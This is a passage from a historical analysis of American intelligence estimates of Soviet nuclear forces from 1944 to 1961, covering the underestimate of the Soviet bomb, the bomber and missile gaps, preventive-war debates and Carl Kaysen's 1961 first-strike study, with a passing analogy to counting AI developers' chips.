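Groves believed that the United States and Britain could starve the Soviet program of uranium. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had set up the Combined Development Trust to take control of the world's known supplies, and after the war Groves used it to keep uranium from the Soviet Union. He also pressed for controls on exports of equipment. American analysts knew from prewar surveys that the Soviet Union had no rich ore. But Groves did not understand, Houghton says, that ore with a uranium content of 1 or 2 percent would also work, though it took longer to refine. By 1946 the Soviet Union was mining usable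 deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence had no direct evidence of.

The analysts thought ore was the one input they could count, much as outsiders now count an AI developer's chips, and they trusted their count enough to reject better evidence. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. That much calcium could have produced up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 the analysts recognized that the shipments pointed to two large reactors, but they decided that the Soviet Union lacked the ore for such a project and that the project must be going badly. Steury finds their neglect of the Bitterfeld reports incredible, since the source had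 excellent access and wartime aerial photographs supported his account.

The analysts also based their timetable on the Manhattan Project. They assumed that in mid-1947 the Soviet Union had, at best, a small reactor like the one American physicists had started in December 1942. The Americans had needed another two and a half years to build a bomb, so the analysts put the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb at January 1950. But Soviet scientists did not have to repeat all that work, because they knew that a bomb was possible and had information that spies had stolen from the Manhattan Project. In July 1950 the CIA still believed that spying had not helped them.

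Burr estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. By that estimate, the first Soviet test would have come in 1950 or 1951 without spying, still two or three years before the date the CIA thought most probable, so ignorance of the spying explains at most about half of the CIA's error.

Even good intelligence could mislead. Gordon Arneson of the State Department wrote in a cover note to the July 1949 joint estimate that the agencies finally had definite proof of a large Soviet program to make heavy water. A reactor that makes plutonium from natural uranium needs either heavy water or very pure graphite to slow its neutrons, and Arneson reported that there were not even rumors that the Soviets had graphite that pure. If the Soviet Union was using only heavy water, it could not have a bomb before mid-1951. But the plutonium for the first bomb came from a graphite reactor, according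 to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. The agencies also had evidence of a finished plant that appeared to be for extracting plutonium, but Arneson allowed that the Soviets might have built it before they had any plutonium to extract.

Contempt for Soviet technology also played a part. According to a joke of the time, which Houghton quotes from the physicist Herbert York, Soviet agents could not smuggle a bomb into an American city in a suitcase because the Soviet Union had not yet learned to make a suitcase.

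Few people in the intelligence agencies were looking hard enough to correct these mistakes. The CIA's estimates office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none devoted to the Soviet bomb. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, its analysts again gave mid-1953 as the expected date of the first Soviet bomb. During the war, fear of a German bomb had led Groves to build an effective intelligence service, which discovered in 1944 that Germany was far behind. The government largely dismantled that service after the war and was slow to replace it, because officials thought they had years before the Soviets got a bomb. Houghton describes this as a vicious cycle in which poor intelligence produced reassuring estimates, which removed the pressure to improve the intelligence.

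### How the United States found out

On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filters. The dust set off the 112th alert of a new detection system, and the previous 111 all had natural causes. The Air Force and the British sent up more planes, and the Navy found traces in rainwater. American scientists concluded that the Soviet Union had exploded a plutonium bomb in the last days of August, and Truman announced the news on 23 September. The detection network had begun routine operation only that spring, so the United States might well have missed a test held a year earlier.

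Burr explains that Soviet leaders had meant to keep the test secret because they did not want to give the United States a reason to build weapons faster. They had not known that the Americans could detect it. After Truman's announcement, they tried to suggest that they had had the bomb since 1947. American intelligence, which had underestimated the Soviet program, soon began to overestimate Soviet capabilities, as it would again with bombers and missiles. In October 1949, Air Force intelligence judged that Soviet planes could already drop atomic bombs on the northwestern United States, though the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons even at the end of 1951.

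### The argument for preventive war

Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, told a reporter early in 1946 that the only defense against an atomic bomb was to "hit it before it starts." RAND records similar views among other officers. Groves wrote to Congress in January 1946 that, without an enforceable world agreement, the United States and its allies must have "exclusive supremacy." Faculty and students at the Air War College concluded in 1948 that only military action before the Soviet Union had atomic weapons could bring lasting security. The military historian Gian Gentile thinks the idea was widespread, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans disliked the thought of striking first.

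According to RAND, the open advocates of preventive war were a small minority and had no influence on Truman in the 1940s. Stimson, by then out of office, called their proposal "worse than nonsense." RAND finds no evidence for some historians' claim that senior defense officials urged Truman to start a preventive war in 1948, when the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin.

RAND also finds no sign that calls for preventive war increased immediately after the Soviet test. Truman ordered a review of American strategy, and a State Department team under Paul Nitze drafted it as NSC-68 between February and April 1950. According to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze thought war was considerably more likely than it had been the previous fall. His team still rejected preventive war, but favored a pre-emptive attack if the Soviet Union was about to strike.

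Calls for preventive war grew louder after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a Boston speech that August that the United States should become the first "aggressor for peace." Truman reprimanded him. The Air Force removed Air University commander Orvil Anderson for telling a reporter that he could destroy Russia's atomic bomb sites within a week if ordered to. When former Air Force Secretary Stuart Symington sent Truman a plan that could have ended in an atomic attack on Russia, the president called it "malarky."

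Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, took the idea of preventive war more seriously. The Soviet Union tested a much more powerful bomb in August 1953, and in September Eisenhower wrote to his Secretary of State that an endless arms race might oblige the United States to consider whether to begin a war at the "most propitious moment." In May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested deliberately provoking a war before the Soviet Union had enough hydrogen bombs to threaten American territory. According to RAND, Eisenhower almost certainly never came close to considering preventive war a reasonable policy. But he told his advisers in June 1954 that he had raised the question more than once, and never facetiously. He formally rejected preventive war in January 1955.

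### Why neither president attacked

Bas and Coe left open whether the United States held back before 1949 because the losses in a war would have been too great or because it seemed to have plenty of time. Some evidence supports the second explanation. After speaking to officials in November 1947, Hanson Baldwin, the military editor of the *New York Times*, reported that some of the "terrific sense of urgency" of 1945 had gone. "We still have time," he wrote. But expecting a long monopoly did not make everyone patient. Groves's forecast was one of the longest, yet he was among those most determined to protect the monopoly.

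The United States also had very little usable atomic force, much less than the word "monopoly" suggested. It had two atomic bombs at the end of 1945, nine in July 1946, thirteen in July 1947 and fifty in July 1948. At the end of 1946, only 30 of its bombers could carry them, and to reach many Soviet targets the crews would have had to fly one-way missions. Truman had no formal briefing on the stockpile until April 1947, and was shocked to learn how small it was.

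In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon told the Joint Chiefs that the planned atomic attack, which Holloway says would have struck seventy Soviet cities, would neither make the Soviet Union surrender nor stop its army from advancing quickly into Western Europe. These findings must have strengthened the case for restraint inside the government. They cannot explain most of the earlier opposition to preventive war, because the critics generally did not know how few bombs there were, although several of the generals who called for such a war did.

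Pressure to attack did not surge when the belief in a long monopoly collapsed in September 1949, which suggests that this belief had not been holding back a strike. The evidence is imperfect, because Truman learned of the monopoly's end only after the fact, and advance warning might have tempted him to attack. But the United States still had time to strike before the Soviet Union could build a large arsenal, which would take years. The historian Marc Trachtenberg called the remaining American advantage a "wasting asset" in the title of an article on 1949 to 1954. American officials knew that the advantage was shrinking, and Truman still approved a strategy that ruled out preventive war.

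By the summer of 1953 the United States had about 1,000 bombs, while the Soviet Union had an estimated 50 or so in 1952. Advisers discussed preventive war most seriously in this period, as one would expect if their interest depended on having the means and a deadline. Even so, a Pentagon study group reported in February 1955 that an atomic offensive would kill 60 million people in the Soviet bloc and still might not disable the Soviet atomic force.

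Other objections to preventive war hardly changed from one president to the next. Eisenhower doubted the United States could occupy the Soviet Union after defeating it, and James Forrestal, Truman's Secretary of Defense, had worried about the same thing. Western European governments feared that their countries would be the battlefield. Many officials thought starting a war would be plainly wrong, and Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." The public seems to have agreed. In a Gallup poll in July 1950, only 14 percent of Americans wanted to declare war on the Soviet Union. In 1954, fewer than 14 percent wanted to attack while the United States was still ahead in bombs, and 75 percent did not.

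The timing therefore suggests that the drawbacks of attacking did more than the mistaken forecast to prevent an attack. In terms of the strike condition, they were so great that correcting the belief about duration did not change the decision. The forecast may have had more effect on what the United States built. Truman sped up production of atomic bombs and approved the hydrogen bomb only after the Soviet test. Had he known in 1946 that he had three years left, he would have had a reason to expand the arsenal sooner, though postwar budgets were tight. He might then have had many more bombs in the last months of the monopoly, and advisers who knew it was about to end.

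## The bomber gap and the missile gap, 1955–1961

American intelligence had expected the Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came. In the following decade it made the opposite mistake and expected far more Soviet bombers and missiles than the Soviet Union was building. The United States was ahead in both weapons, but many officials, senators and journalists came to believe it was falling behind, and they called the supposed Soviet advantages the bomber gap and the missile gap.

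### The bombers that flew past twice

In April 1954, officers from the American embassy in Moscow watched an air show rehearsal and counted at least twelve jet bombers of a new type, which the United States named the Bison. The Bison seemed able to reach American cities. At the Aviation Day display on 13 July 1955 they counted 28, in one formation of ten and two of nine. Air Force intelligence inferred that the Soviet Union had built about twice as many as it had flown.

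The officers had probably counted the same planes more than once. Pedlow and Welzenbach (1992), in *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance*, say that a single group of ten bombers circled out of sight and made several passes. The journalist Fred Kaplan calls this an unconfirmed theory in a 1983 chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. But Pedlow and Welzenbach wrote for the CIA with full access to its records, so their account is more trustworthy.

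The display seemed to confirm a forecast that rested mostly on estimates of factory capacity and assumptions about Soviet aims. Analysts used wartime German photographs of the Moscow factory that made the Bison to work out from its floor space how many bombers it could produce. They assumed that it ran two shifts, that its workers would get faster with practice, and that a second factory would open. They also assumed that the Soviet Union wanted to destroy a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers. The 1956 NIE predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States within four or five years, and at one point the Air Force expected 600 to 800 Bisons. According to Pedlow and Welzenbach, General Nathan Twining, the Air Force chief of staff, told senators early in 1956 that Bisons already outnumbered B-52s, the newest American heavy bombers.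 He expected the Soviet Union to stay ahead for some time.

Soviet factories built only about 90 Bisons in all. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), an NIE issued that June, put the whole Soviet force of heavy bombers and tankers, including a second type of bomber, at about 150. The forecast of 500 was more than three times that number. The United States built nearly 750 B-52s and some 2,000 smaller B-47s.

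According to Pedlow and Welzenbach's history, U-2 spy planes flew over nine Soviet long-range bomber bases in July 1956, and the photographs showed no Bisons at any of them. The Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100. The White House used this evidence to refuse the Air Force's requests for more B-52s. The history rules out a popular account in which the U-2 made the error in the estimate worse. In that account, the plane photographed 30 Bisons at an airfield near Leningrad that month, and analysts multiplied them by the number of Soviet bomber bases.

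Fred Kaplan credits economists at the CIA instead. They studied the numbers painted on the bombers' tails and found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19. Other markings showed when each plane had left the factory, and the factory would not have had time between those dates to build the missing planes. It was therefore making bombers in batches of five, while the Air Force had assumed batches of ten.

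The two accounts are compatible, because the U-2 was so secret that many CIA analysts never saw its photographs. According to the CIA's history, the photographs were the main evidence for the lower production figures that the agency began to give out in November 1956. But the agency could not tell Congress about the photographs, and some members suspected that the White House had ordered the lower figures to save money. Analysts reached a similar conclusion from the tail numbers, which they could debate more openly. The Air Force still resisted the lower figures until the autumn of 1957, when a new Soviet weapon made the argument about bombers seem out of date.

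### From 500 missiles to a handful

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States in minutes and could not be shot down. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Soviet Union was ahead in testing, since the American program was still having well-publicized failures. But the United States deployed an ICBM first, in September 1959. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* concludes that the United States never had fewer ICBMs in service than the Soviet Union during the missile gap scare.

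According to the first estimate after Sputnik, in November 1957, the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it hurried. Fred Kaplan says there was no solid evidence for this and that Air Force intelligence had simply kept the figure of 500 and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs." A special estimate in December moved the date even earlier, to between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Howard Stoertz, a CIA analyst who reviewed the episode in 1968, called this the greatest overestimate of all. His paper is part of the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

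The table shows how the estimates for mid-1961 fell. From 1960 they counted launchers, since a missile without a launcher cannot be fired.

| Date of estimate | Main figure | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 missiles | – | – |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers | 185 | Low end of the range |
| August 1960 | Between 50 and 200 | About 200 | About 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
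| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | 10–25 |

The true figure for mid-1961 was four, according to the CIA's later analysis of the whole Soviet program. Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter report that analysis in a once-secret history, which Bird and Bird also reprint. The February 1960 forecast, made only sixteen months ahead, was therefore at least 35 times too high.

Other sources give figures that seem to disagree with these. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* cites the former Pentagon adviser Daniel Ellsberg's recollection that the 1961 NIE counted four Soviet ICBMs against about forty American ones. The September NIE, the CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), gives 10 to 25. Ellsberg had the number of missiles right but its source wrong. Fred Kaplan's figure of 175 to 270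 for mid-1961, from the February 1960 estimate, differs because it counts missiles, including those without launchers. He also places the Army and Navy's much lower figures in that estimate, but Parkinson and Potter, who worked from the classified texts, place them in the next one, from August. The Arms Control Association counts only two Soviet ICBMs in service at the end of 1960, while Parkinson and Potter count four launchers in the middle of that year. They may differ over whether to count a launch pad at the test range. By any of these figures, the United States was well ahead.

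### What the analysts could see

American intelligence was good at monitoring Soviet missile tests. A radar in Turkey tracked the missiles in flight, other stations picked up the signals the missiles transmitted, and U-2s photographed the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. The CIA could use this evidence to work out a missile's range, accuracy and warhead size. But it had almost no evidence of how many missiles the Soviet Union was making or where it was deploying them.

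Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the NIEs, admitted in a February 1961 note that the evidence on ICBM production and deployment was so fragmentary that the analysts would "prefer to pass over it completely" and give no numbers. They gave numbers anyway because the ICBM was the one Soviet threat the United States could not counter, and defense planners needed a figure. Kent meant the note for the CIA director to use in briefing Congress, and it stayed unpublished. If Congress had seen his reservation in that form a year or two earlier, senators might have argued less about which number was right.

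The tests misled the analysts. The first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, flew well, and continued testing suggested that the Soviet Union meant to deploy it widely. But the missile was enormous, it could not stay fueled for long, and every launch site needed a huge amount of equipment. The analysts later concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy very few SS-6s and concentrate on a better missile.

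The slow pace of Soviet ICBM testing was an early sign of this decision. In November 1958 a panel of outside experts expected 20 to 30 more tests by the following July, but there had been only 15 by August 1959. The panel concluded that the program was "deliberate" rather than a crash effort. It did not much change its estimate of how large the force might become, and still allowed for as many as 400 to 500 operational missiles by late 1962.

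American intelligence could not find the missiles that its estimates assumed. Early in 1960 the intelligence agencies formed a joint group to check the Air Force's list of suspected launch sites. *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a memoir by a National Security Agency analyst who worked on the problem, says that the group confirmed only one operational site, the test range at Tyuratam. Roland Inlow of the CIA calculated that a program on the scale the estimates assumed would need up to 500,000 construction workers and numerous factories. An effort that large should have left traces even in places the U-2 had not photographed.

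The estimators decided, as Stoertz put it in the CIA paper, that the lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean there was no deployment. This was reasonable while they had photographs of only a small part of the country. Suppose the Soviet Union had ten finished missile bases scattered at random, and American cameras had covered a tenth of the likely territory. They would have missed all ten bases about 35% of the time, so finding none would prove little. If they had covered half the territory, the chance of missing all ten would be about one in a thousand. The analysts were right not to conclude much from the empty photographs, but they gave too little weight to the lack of evidence of workers and factories, which spies and intercepted messages might have revealed without photographs.

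Some of their colleagues in intelligence at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American nuclear bombers, went much further, giving briefings to prove that the Soviet Union was hiding ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Photographs could not refute this theory, because its believers could treat the absence of visible missiles as evidence that the Soviet Union was good at hiding them.

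### "Could build" and "will build"

Until 1960 the estimates described how many missiles the Soviet Union could build if it tried. Politicians compared these figures with the number the United States had planned and budgeted for. In 1959 the Secretary of Defense, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. His successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress in January 1960 that the latest estimate described what the Soviet Union probably would do, and that there was no gap.

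The change was an improvement, but it looked like a trick. Senator Lyndon Johnson called the CIA director, Allen Dulles, before a joint hearing to explain why the government had changed its "yardstick." Dulles answered that better evidence had helped his analysts understand Soviet decisions. He was partly wrong, because the estimate he was defending was still 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961, and the actual number was four. Confusing what the Soviets could build with what they would build may explain much of the gap between that estimate and the earlier figure of 500, but it cannot explain why the CIA's own judgment of what was probable was so far off.

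### Who gained from high numbers

The services had access to the same evidence, but Air Force intelligence usually gave the highest estimates and the Army and Navy gave the lowest. The Air Force would receive most of the money if the threat was real, and the Army and Navy competed with it for funds.

Companies and politicians also had something to gain. In the summer of 1958, Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas ICBM, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was missing most of the Soviet missile tests. Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force who hoped to run for president, took Lanphier to see Dulles, who told them that the Soviet Union had tested only six ICBMs. Lanphier objected that a country with so few tests could not have 100 missiles ready by 1959 or 1960, as the official estimate predicted, since in Convair's experience a missile needed at least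 twenty tests. This was a good argument that the estimate was wrong, but Lanphier concluded instead that the CIA had miscounted the tests. A committee looked into his claim and suspected that his sources had been counting tests of shorter-range missiles.

John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. Day notes in *Of myths and missiles* that Dulles briefed him on Soviet missiles for over two hours in July 1960, contrary to the common claim that he did not know the intelligence. But the briefing would not have shown him that the gap was imaginary. The NIE issued nine days later contained 36 dissenting footnotes, and both the CIA and the Air Force expected hundreds of Soviet ICBMs by 1963. Kennedy adopted the more alarming view in a real disagreement, which helped him politically.

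Experts outside the government had even less chance of noticing the disagreement. RAND, the research institute that did much of the Air Force's analysis of nuclear war, stopped receiving NIEs after 1958, when the estimates were at their highest, and then got its figures from the Air Force. Its analysts did not know that some agencies expected 50 missiles, so they thought they were being careful when they tested their conclusions against a Soviet attack with only 150.

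### Khrushchev's bluff

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organized mass production of ICBMs, and on another occasion he bragged that its factories were turning out missiles "like sausages." When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev said that the number of missiles mattered less than Americans' belief in Soviet power.

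The CIA made a serious mistake in a June 1959 paper by accepting Khrushchev's claim of mass production as fact. Fearon's argument about announcements implies that the boast was very weak evidence. The analysts might have noticed that it was convenient for Khrushchev, who was then demanding that the Western powers give way over Berlin.

The bluff worked only because the Soviet Union was closed to outsiders. In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that each country let the other photograph its military bases from the air, and Khrushchev rejected the offer almost at once. If he had agreed, the photographs would have shown how few bombers he had, and later how few missiles. The bluff made the Soviet Union look equal to the United States for some years, but it also gave the United States a reason to build more missiles, which left the Soviet Union further behind.

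### Bias or missing evidence

Many later writers have blamed the missile gap on bias, and the spread of the estimates supports them. If missing evidence had been the only problem, the services' errors should not have matched their budget interests so closely. The Air Force also kept its estimate of about 50 in September 1961, after everyone else had accepted 10 to 25.

But the CIA did not buy missiles, and its estimates were also far too high. They fell from 50–100 launchers in June 1961 to 10–25 in September after new evidence came in, though nobody's interests had changed. Missing evidence therefore better explains why the government as a whole was so wrong, while bias explains why the agencies disagreed and why the public mostly heard the highest figures.

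A shortage of evidence does not explain why almost everyone overestimated Soviet bomber and missile forces, since the same shortage had produced an underestimate of the Soviet Union in the 1940s. The assumptions that analysts used in place of evidence had changed. Before 1949 many of them thought Soviet industry was backward. After Sputnik they thought it could do almost anything, and even the skeptics at the CIA believed that Soviet leaders wanted a large force aimed at the United States. The September 1961 estimate still said that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBM launchers as soon as practicable.

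The Army and Navy estimates were the closest to the truth, but few people took them seriously because the low figures obviously suited the two services' budgets and the Navy had a poor record. The Navy's intelligence chief had worked on the Manhattan Project and refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had built an atomic bomb. An agency can be right partly because of its prejudices, and colleagues who know about them may have good reason to ignore it.

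The same analysts were much more accurate about shorter-range missiles. In September 1961 they estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for missiles that could hit Europe and other nearby regions, and new photographs strongly supported the figure they had given in June. This does not show that their methods were sound, because anyone who always expects a large force will be right when the force is large.

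### How satellites settled the question

To disprove the missile gap, the United States had to show that most of the Soviet Union contained no missiles. The U-2 could not do this, partly because Eisenhower grounded it for much of the time, fearing that its flights over the Soviet Union might start a war. He stopped them for sixteen months at the height of the controversy. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 whose route included two suspected missile sites, Plesetsk and Yur'ya, and the flights ended for good. Parkinson and Potter think that the plane's photographs would have shown launch facilities at both sites and cast doubt on the basis of the estimates.

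The U-2's replacement, a satellite called Corona that dropped its film back to earth in a capsule, first brought back usable photographs in August 1960, on the program's fourteenth attempt. That one mission produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together, though its photographs were much less sharp. A mission in December photographed an ICBM site, at Plesetsk, for the first time. By the summer of 1961 the satellites had shown that many of the suspected sites were not missile bases and others were still under construction. The September NIE claimed good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be.

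Two other discoveries helped the analysts make sense of the photographs. In October 1960 a new Soviet missile exploded at Tyuratam, killing the commander of the Soviet rocket forces and many others. American analysts pieced together what had happened and realized that the Soviet Union was developing a replacement for the SS-6, which made it less likely that the SS-6 was being deployed in large numbers. Then in the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, reported that Khrushchev's ICBM force hardly existed, though Parkinson and Potter say that his word alone would not have been enough.

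Once the analysts had an accurate picture of the existing Soviet missile force, they forecast its growth well. In September 1961 they predicted 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. The February 1960 estimate had predicted 350 to 450 for the same date. Most of the error in the earlier forecast thus seems to have come from misjudging what the Soviet Union had already decided, a mistake that better photographs could correct.

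### More weapons and a dangerous year

After Sputnik, the United States began or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programs. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that this buildup was unnecessary and hastened the arrival of missiles that leave a president only minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of attack. The United States was already planning to have 65 Atlas missiles by 1961, so the fear of a gap probably affected the speed and size of the buildup more than whether it happened. The Air Force also used the high estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles to argue for a larger bomber fleet.

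The estimates also suggested that the Soviet Union would soon have a temporary advantage. American bombers stood in the open at a limited number of bases, and a few well-aimed missiles could destroy each base. According to the August 1960 NIE, the Soviet Union would be able to damage most of SAC's bases in a first salvo by mid-1961 if the Air Force's figures were right, and by the end of that year if the CIA's were. The danger would then pass as the United States put new missiles in hardened shelters and on submarines. As late as June 1961, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union might already be able to attack every operational SAC base with missiles alone. Because American officials had overestimated the size of the Soviet force, they expected a brief Soviet advantage that never existed.

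SAC responded by spreading its bombers over more bases and planning to keep some in the air at all times. Fred Kaplan notes that these measures also served the Air Force's interests, since planes that flew constantly wore out sooner and needed replacing. The Air Force resisted a proposal to put its bombers in underground shelters, which would have cost a great deal and weakened the case for the other measures.

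There is little direct evidence on whether all this made Washington readier to strike first, but it could have. A commander who thinks a surprise attack would destroy most of the bombers has a strong reason to launch them as soon as an attack seems likely, and American strategy since NSC-68 had favored pre-emption if the Soviet Union was about to strike. In a serious crisis in 1961, a false alarm might have been more dangerous than if officials had known the truth.

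On balance, though, the mistake seems to have made the United States more cautious. Most of the money and effort went into weapons that could survive an attack, and a government with such weapons has less need to fire first. Officials also expected the Soviet advantage to be short, which gave them a reason to avoid a confrontation until it had passed. And preventive war must have looked less attractive to anyone who thought the Soviet Union could answer it with 100 or more ICBMs. In the strike model, underrating the size of a lead lowers p, the chance that a strike would succeed.

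Eisenhower's view mattered most, since only he could have ordered an attack before 1961, and he did not share the panic. He had asked an aide, General Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had happened to the bomber gap, and learned that it had come from a chain of false assumptions. When claims of a missile gap appeared, he resisted them. He could not tell his critics about the U-2, so they concluded that he was complacent or badly informed. His doubts probably did as much as any official estimate to keep American policy steady.

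In 1961, US officials worried about a temporary Soviet advantage while overlooking a much larger American one. The United States had about ten times as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union and far more bombers. Once officials understood this, some of them studied a first strike.

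## American first-strike studies after the missile gap was disproved, 1961

In June 1961 Khrushchev gave the Western powers until December to accept a German peace treaty that would make West Berlin a "free city." The city lay deep inside East Germany, and Soviet forces nearby could have overrun its small Western garrison in a few days. American plans to defend it therefore depended on the threat of nuclear war. While officials worked on those plans, they were learning how few Soviet missiles could reach the United States. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, recalled in a WGBH interview that he and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had concluded by February or March that the missile gap was in America's favor. The official estimate of Soviet launchers did not fall to 10 to 25 until September.

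### The July briefing

On 20 July 1961 the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, which studied each year how a nuclear war might go, briefed Kennedy and his advisers. Colonel Howard Burris, Vice President Lyndon Johnson's military aide, described the meeting in a memo declassified in 1993. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the study assumed "a surprise attack in late 1963, preceded by a period of heightened tensions." Historians disagree about which country the study assumed would attack.

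Purcell and Galbraith, who published the memo of the meeting in The American Prospect (1994), argue that the attacker it describes was the United States. Kennedy asked whether anyone had assessed the damage that a pre-emptive attack would do to the Soviet Union, and Lemnitzer promised to answer him in private. Kennedy also asked about an attack in the winter of 1962, and Allen Dulles of the CIA replied that it would be much less effective because it would involve far fewer missiles. Kennedy then asked how long people would have to stay in shelters, and told those present not to reveal even the subject of the meeting. Purcell and Galbraith infer that military leaders expected the American lead in missiles to make a successful first strike possible by the end of 1963.

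The memo fits a study of a Soviet attack better than a study of an American one. Kennedy would hardly have asked whether anyone had assessed an American attack if he had just heard such an assessment. Dulles's answer also makes sense if the missiles were Soviet, because the CIA expected the Soviet force to grow quickly. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* identifies the subcommittee's 1962 and 1963 reports as the ones in which the United States attacked first. Purcell and Galbraith also cite Roger Hilsman, a former State Department official, who wrote that before mid-1961, analysts had predicted a missile gap that would be widest in about 1963. They take him to mean an American advantage, but the estimates from those years exaggerated Soviet strength and had alarmed Washington.

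Their other evidence is Kennedy's fallout shelter program. They consider the shelters useless against a Soviet attack but useful against fallout drifting back from an American one. But in a White House study that September, Kennedy's own staff predicted that even improvised shelters could greatly reduce American deaths from Soviet retaliation.

The briefing appalled Kennedy. "And we call ourselves the human race," he told Secretary of State Dean Rusk afterwards, according to McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser. Another account places the remark in September. Even if the study was about a Soviet attack, Kennedy's first question shows that he wanted to know what an American attack would do.

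### A raid by 55 bombers

Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on Bundy's staff who had picked bombing targets in the Second World War, wrote the White House study. He developed the idea with Harry Rowen, a Pentagon official. Kaysen's *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) started from SIOP-62, the war plan then in force. At full strength, the plan would send about 2,300 aircraft and missiles, carrying some 3,400 nuclear weapons, against military bases and cities together. Planners expected it to kill 54% of the Soviet population. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) puts the expected deaths in China at 104 million. The plan would have attacked China even if it had stayed out of the war.

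Kaysen doubted that a president would be ready to order such a large attack if Soviet troops turned back three divisions on the way to Berlin. He also thought the attack's size would give the Soviet Union enough warning to retaliate. He proposed that the military plan a much smaller first strike, aimed at the Soviet weapons that could reach the United States.

Kaysen's list had 88 aim points: 46 at the home bases of Soviet bombers, 26 at the staging bases they would use on their way to America, and 16 at what he thought were at most eight ICBM sites. Strikes on the 26 aim points at staging bases could wait about an hour, which left 62 for the first wave. One bomber could hit two targets if they were close together, and Kaysen assumed that 21 of the 62 were close enough to another target to share its bomber, so 41 bombers would be enough. To allow for losing a quarter of the force on the way,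 he raised the number to 55. Missiles would have been faster, but the United States would have only 189 ballistic missiles over the next eight or nine months, and Kaysen considered them unreliable.

The plan depended on surprise, so the bombers were to cross the Soviet border at many points, fly low to avoid detection, and drop all their first bombs within fifteen minutes. Kaysen had some evidence that this could work. An NIE of July 1961, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy*, concluded that Soviet air defenses would lose most of their effectiveness below about 1,000 feet. But Kaysen assumed that they would shoot down no bombers at all. His 25 percent allowance for attrition covered only aircraft that turned back or had accidents while flying low, and he called it "quite arbitrary."

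Kaysen estimated that the first raid would kill fewer than a million Soviet citizens, and probably not many more than 500,000. American deaths would depend on how many Soviet weapons survived. If only a few megatons reached American cities, between 5 and 13 million people would die, because a handful of large bombs could destroy New York and Chicago. He assumed that each Soviet ICBM carried seven megatons, so one or two surviving missiles might be enough to cause that many deaths.

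To keep the surviving Soviet forces from firing, Kaysen wanted to hold back most of the American force and tell Khrushchev that the United States would spare Soviet cities if he spared American ones and accepted American terms. Kaysen admitted he could only speculate whether this would work. Khrushchev would have had to decide within minutes, while bombs were falling on his bases, and trust a government that had just attacked him without warning.

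### The few that might survive

The raid would probably not have destroyed every target. If each of the 16 ICBM aim points had an independent 95% chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying them all would be 44%. For all 62 aim points in the first wave, it would be 4%. Even 95% was optimistic, because SIOP-62 often assigned several weapons to a target, and its planners still put the average chance that at least one would explode there at 87%.

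These figures cover only the targets the Americans knew about. The CIA said in its September estimate that the upper figure of 25 launchers allowed for a few complexes that might be in service but undetected. It also attributed most of the Soviet Union's ability to attack the United States to bombers and submarines. Kaysen recognized that the submarines might be at sea, and that the bombers might be scattered to other bases or already in the air with bombs on board.

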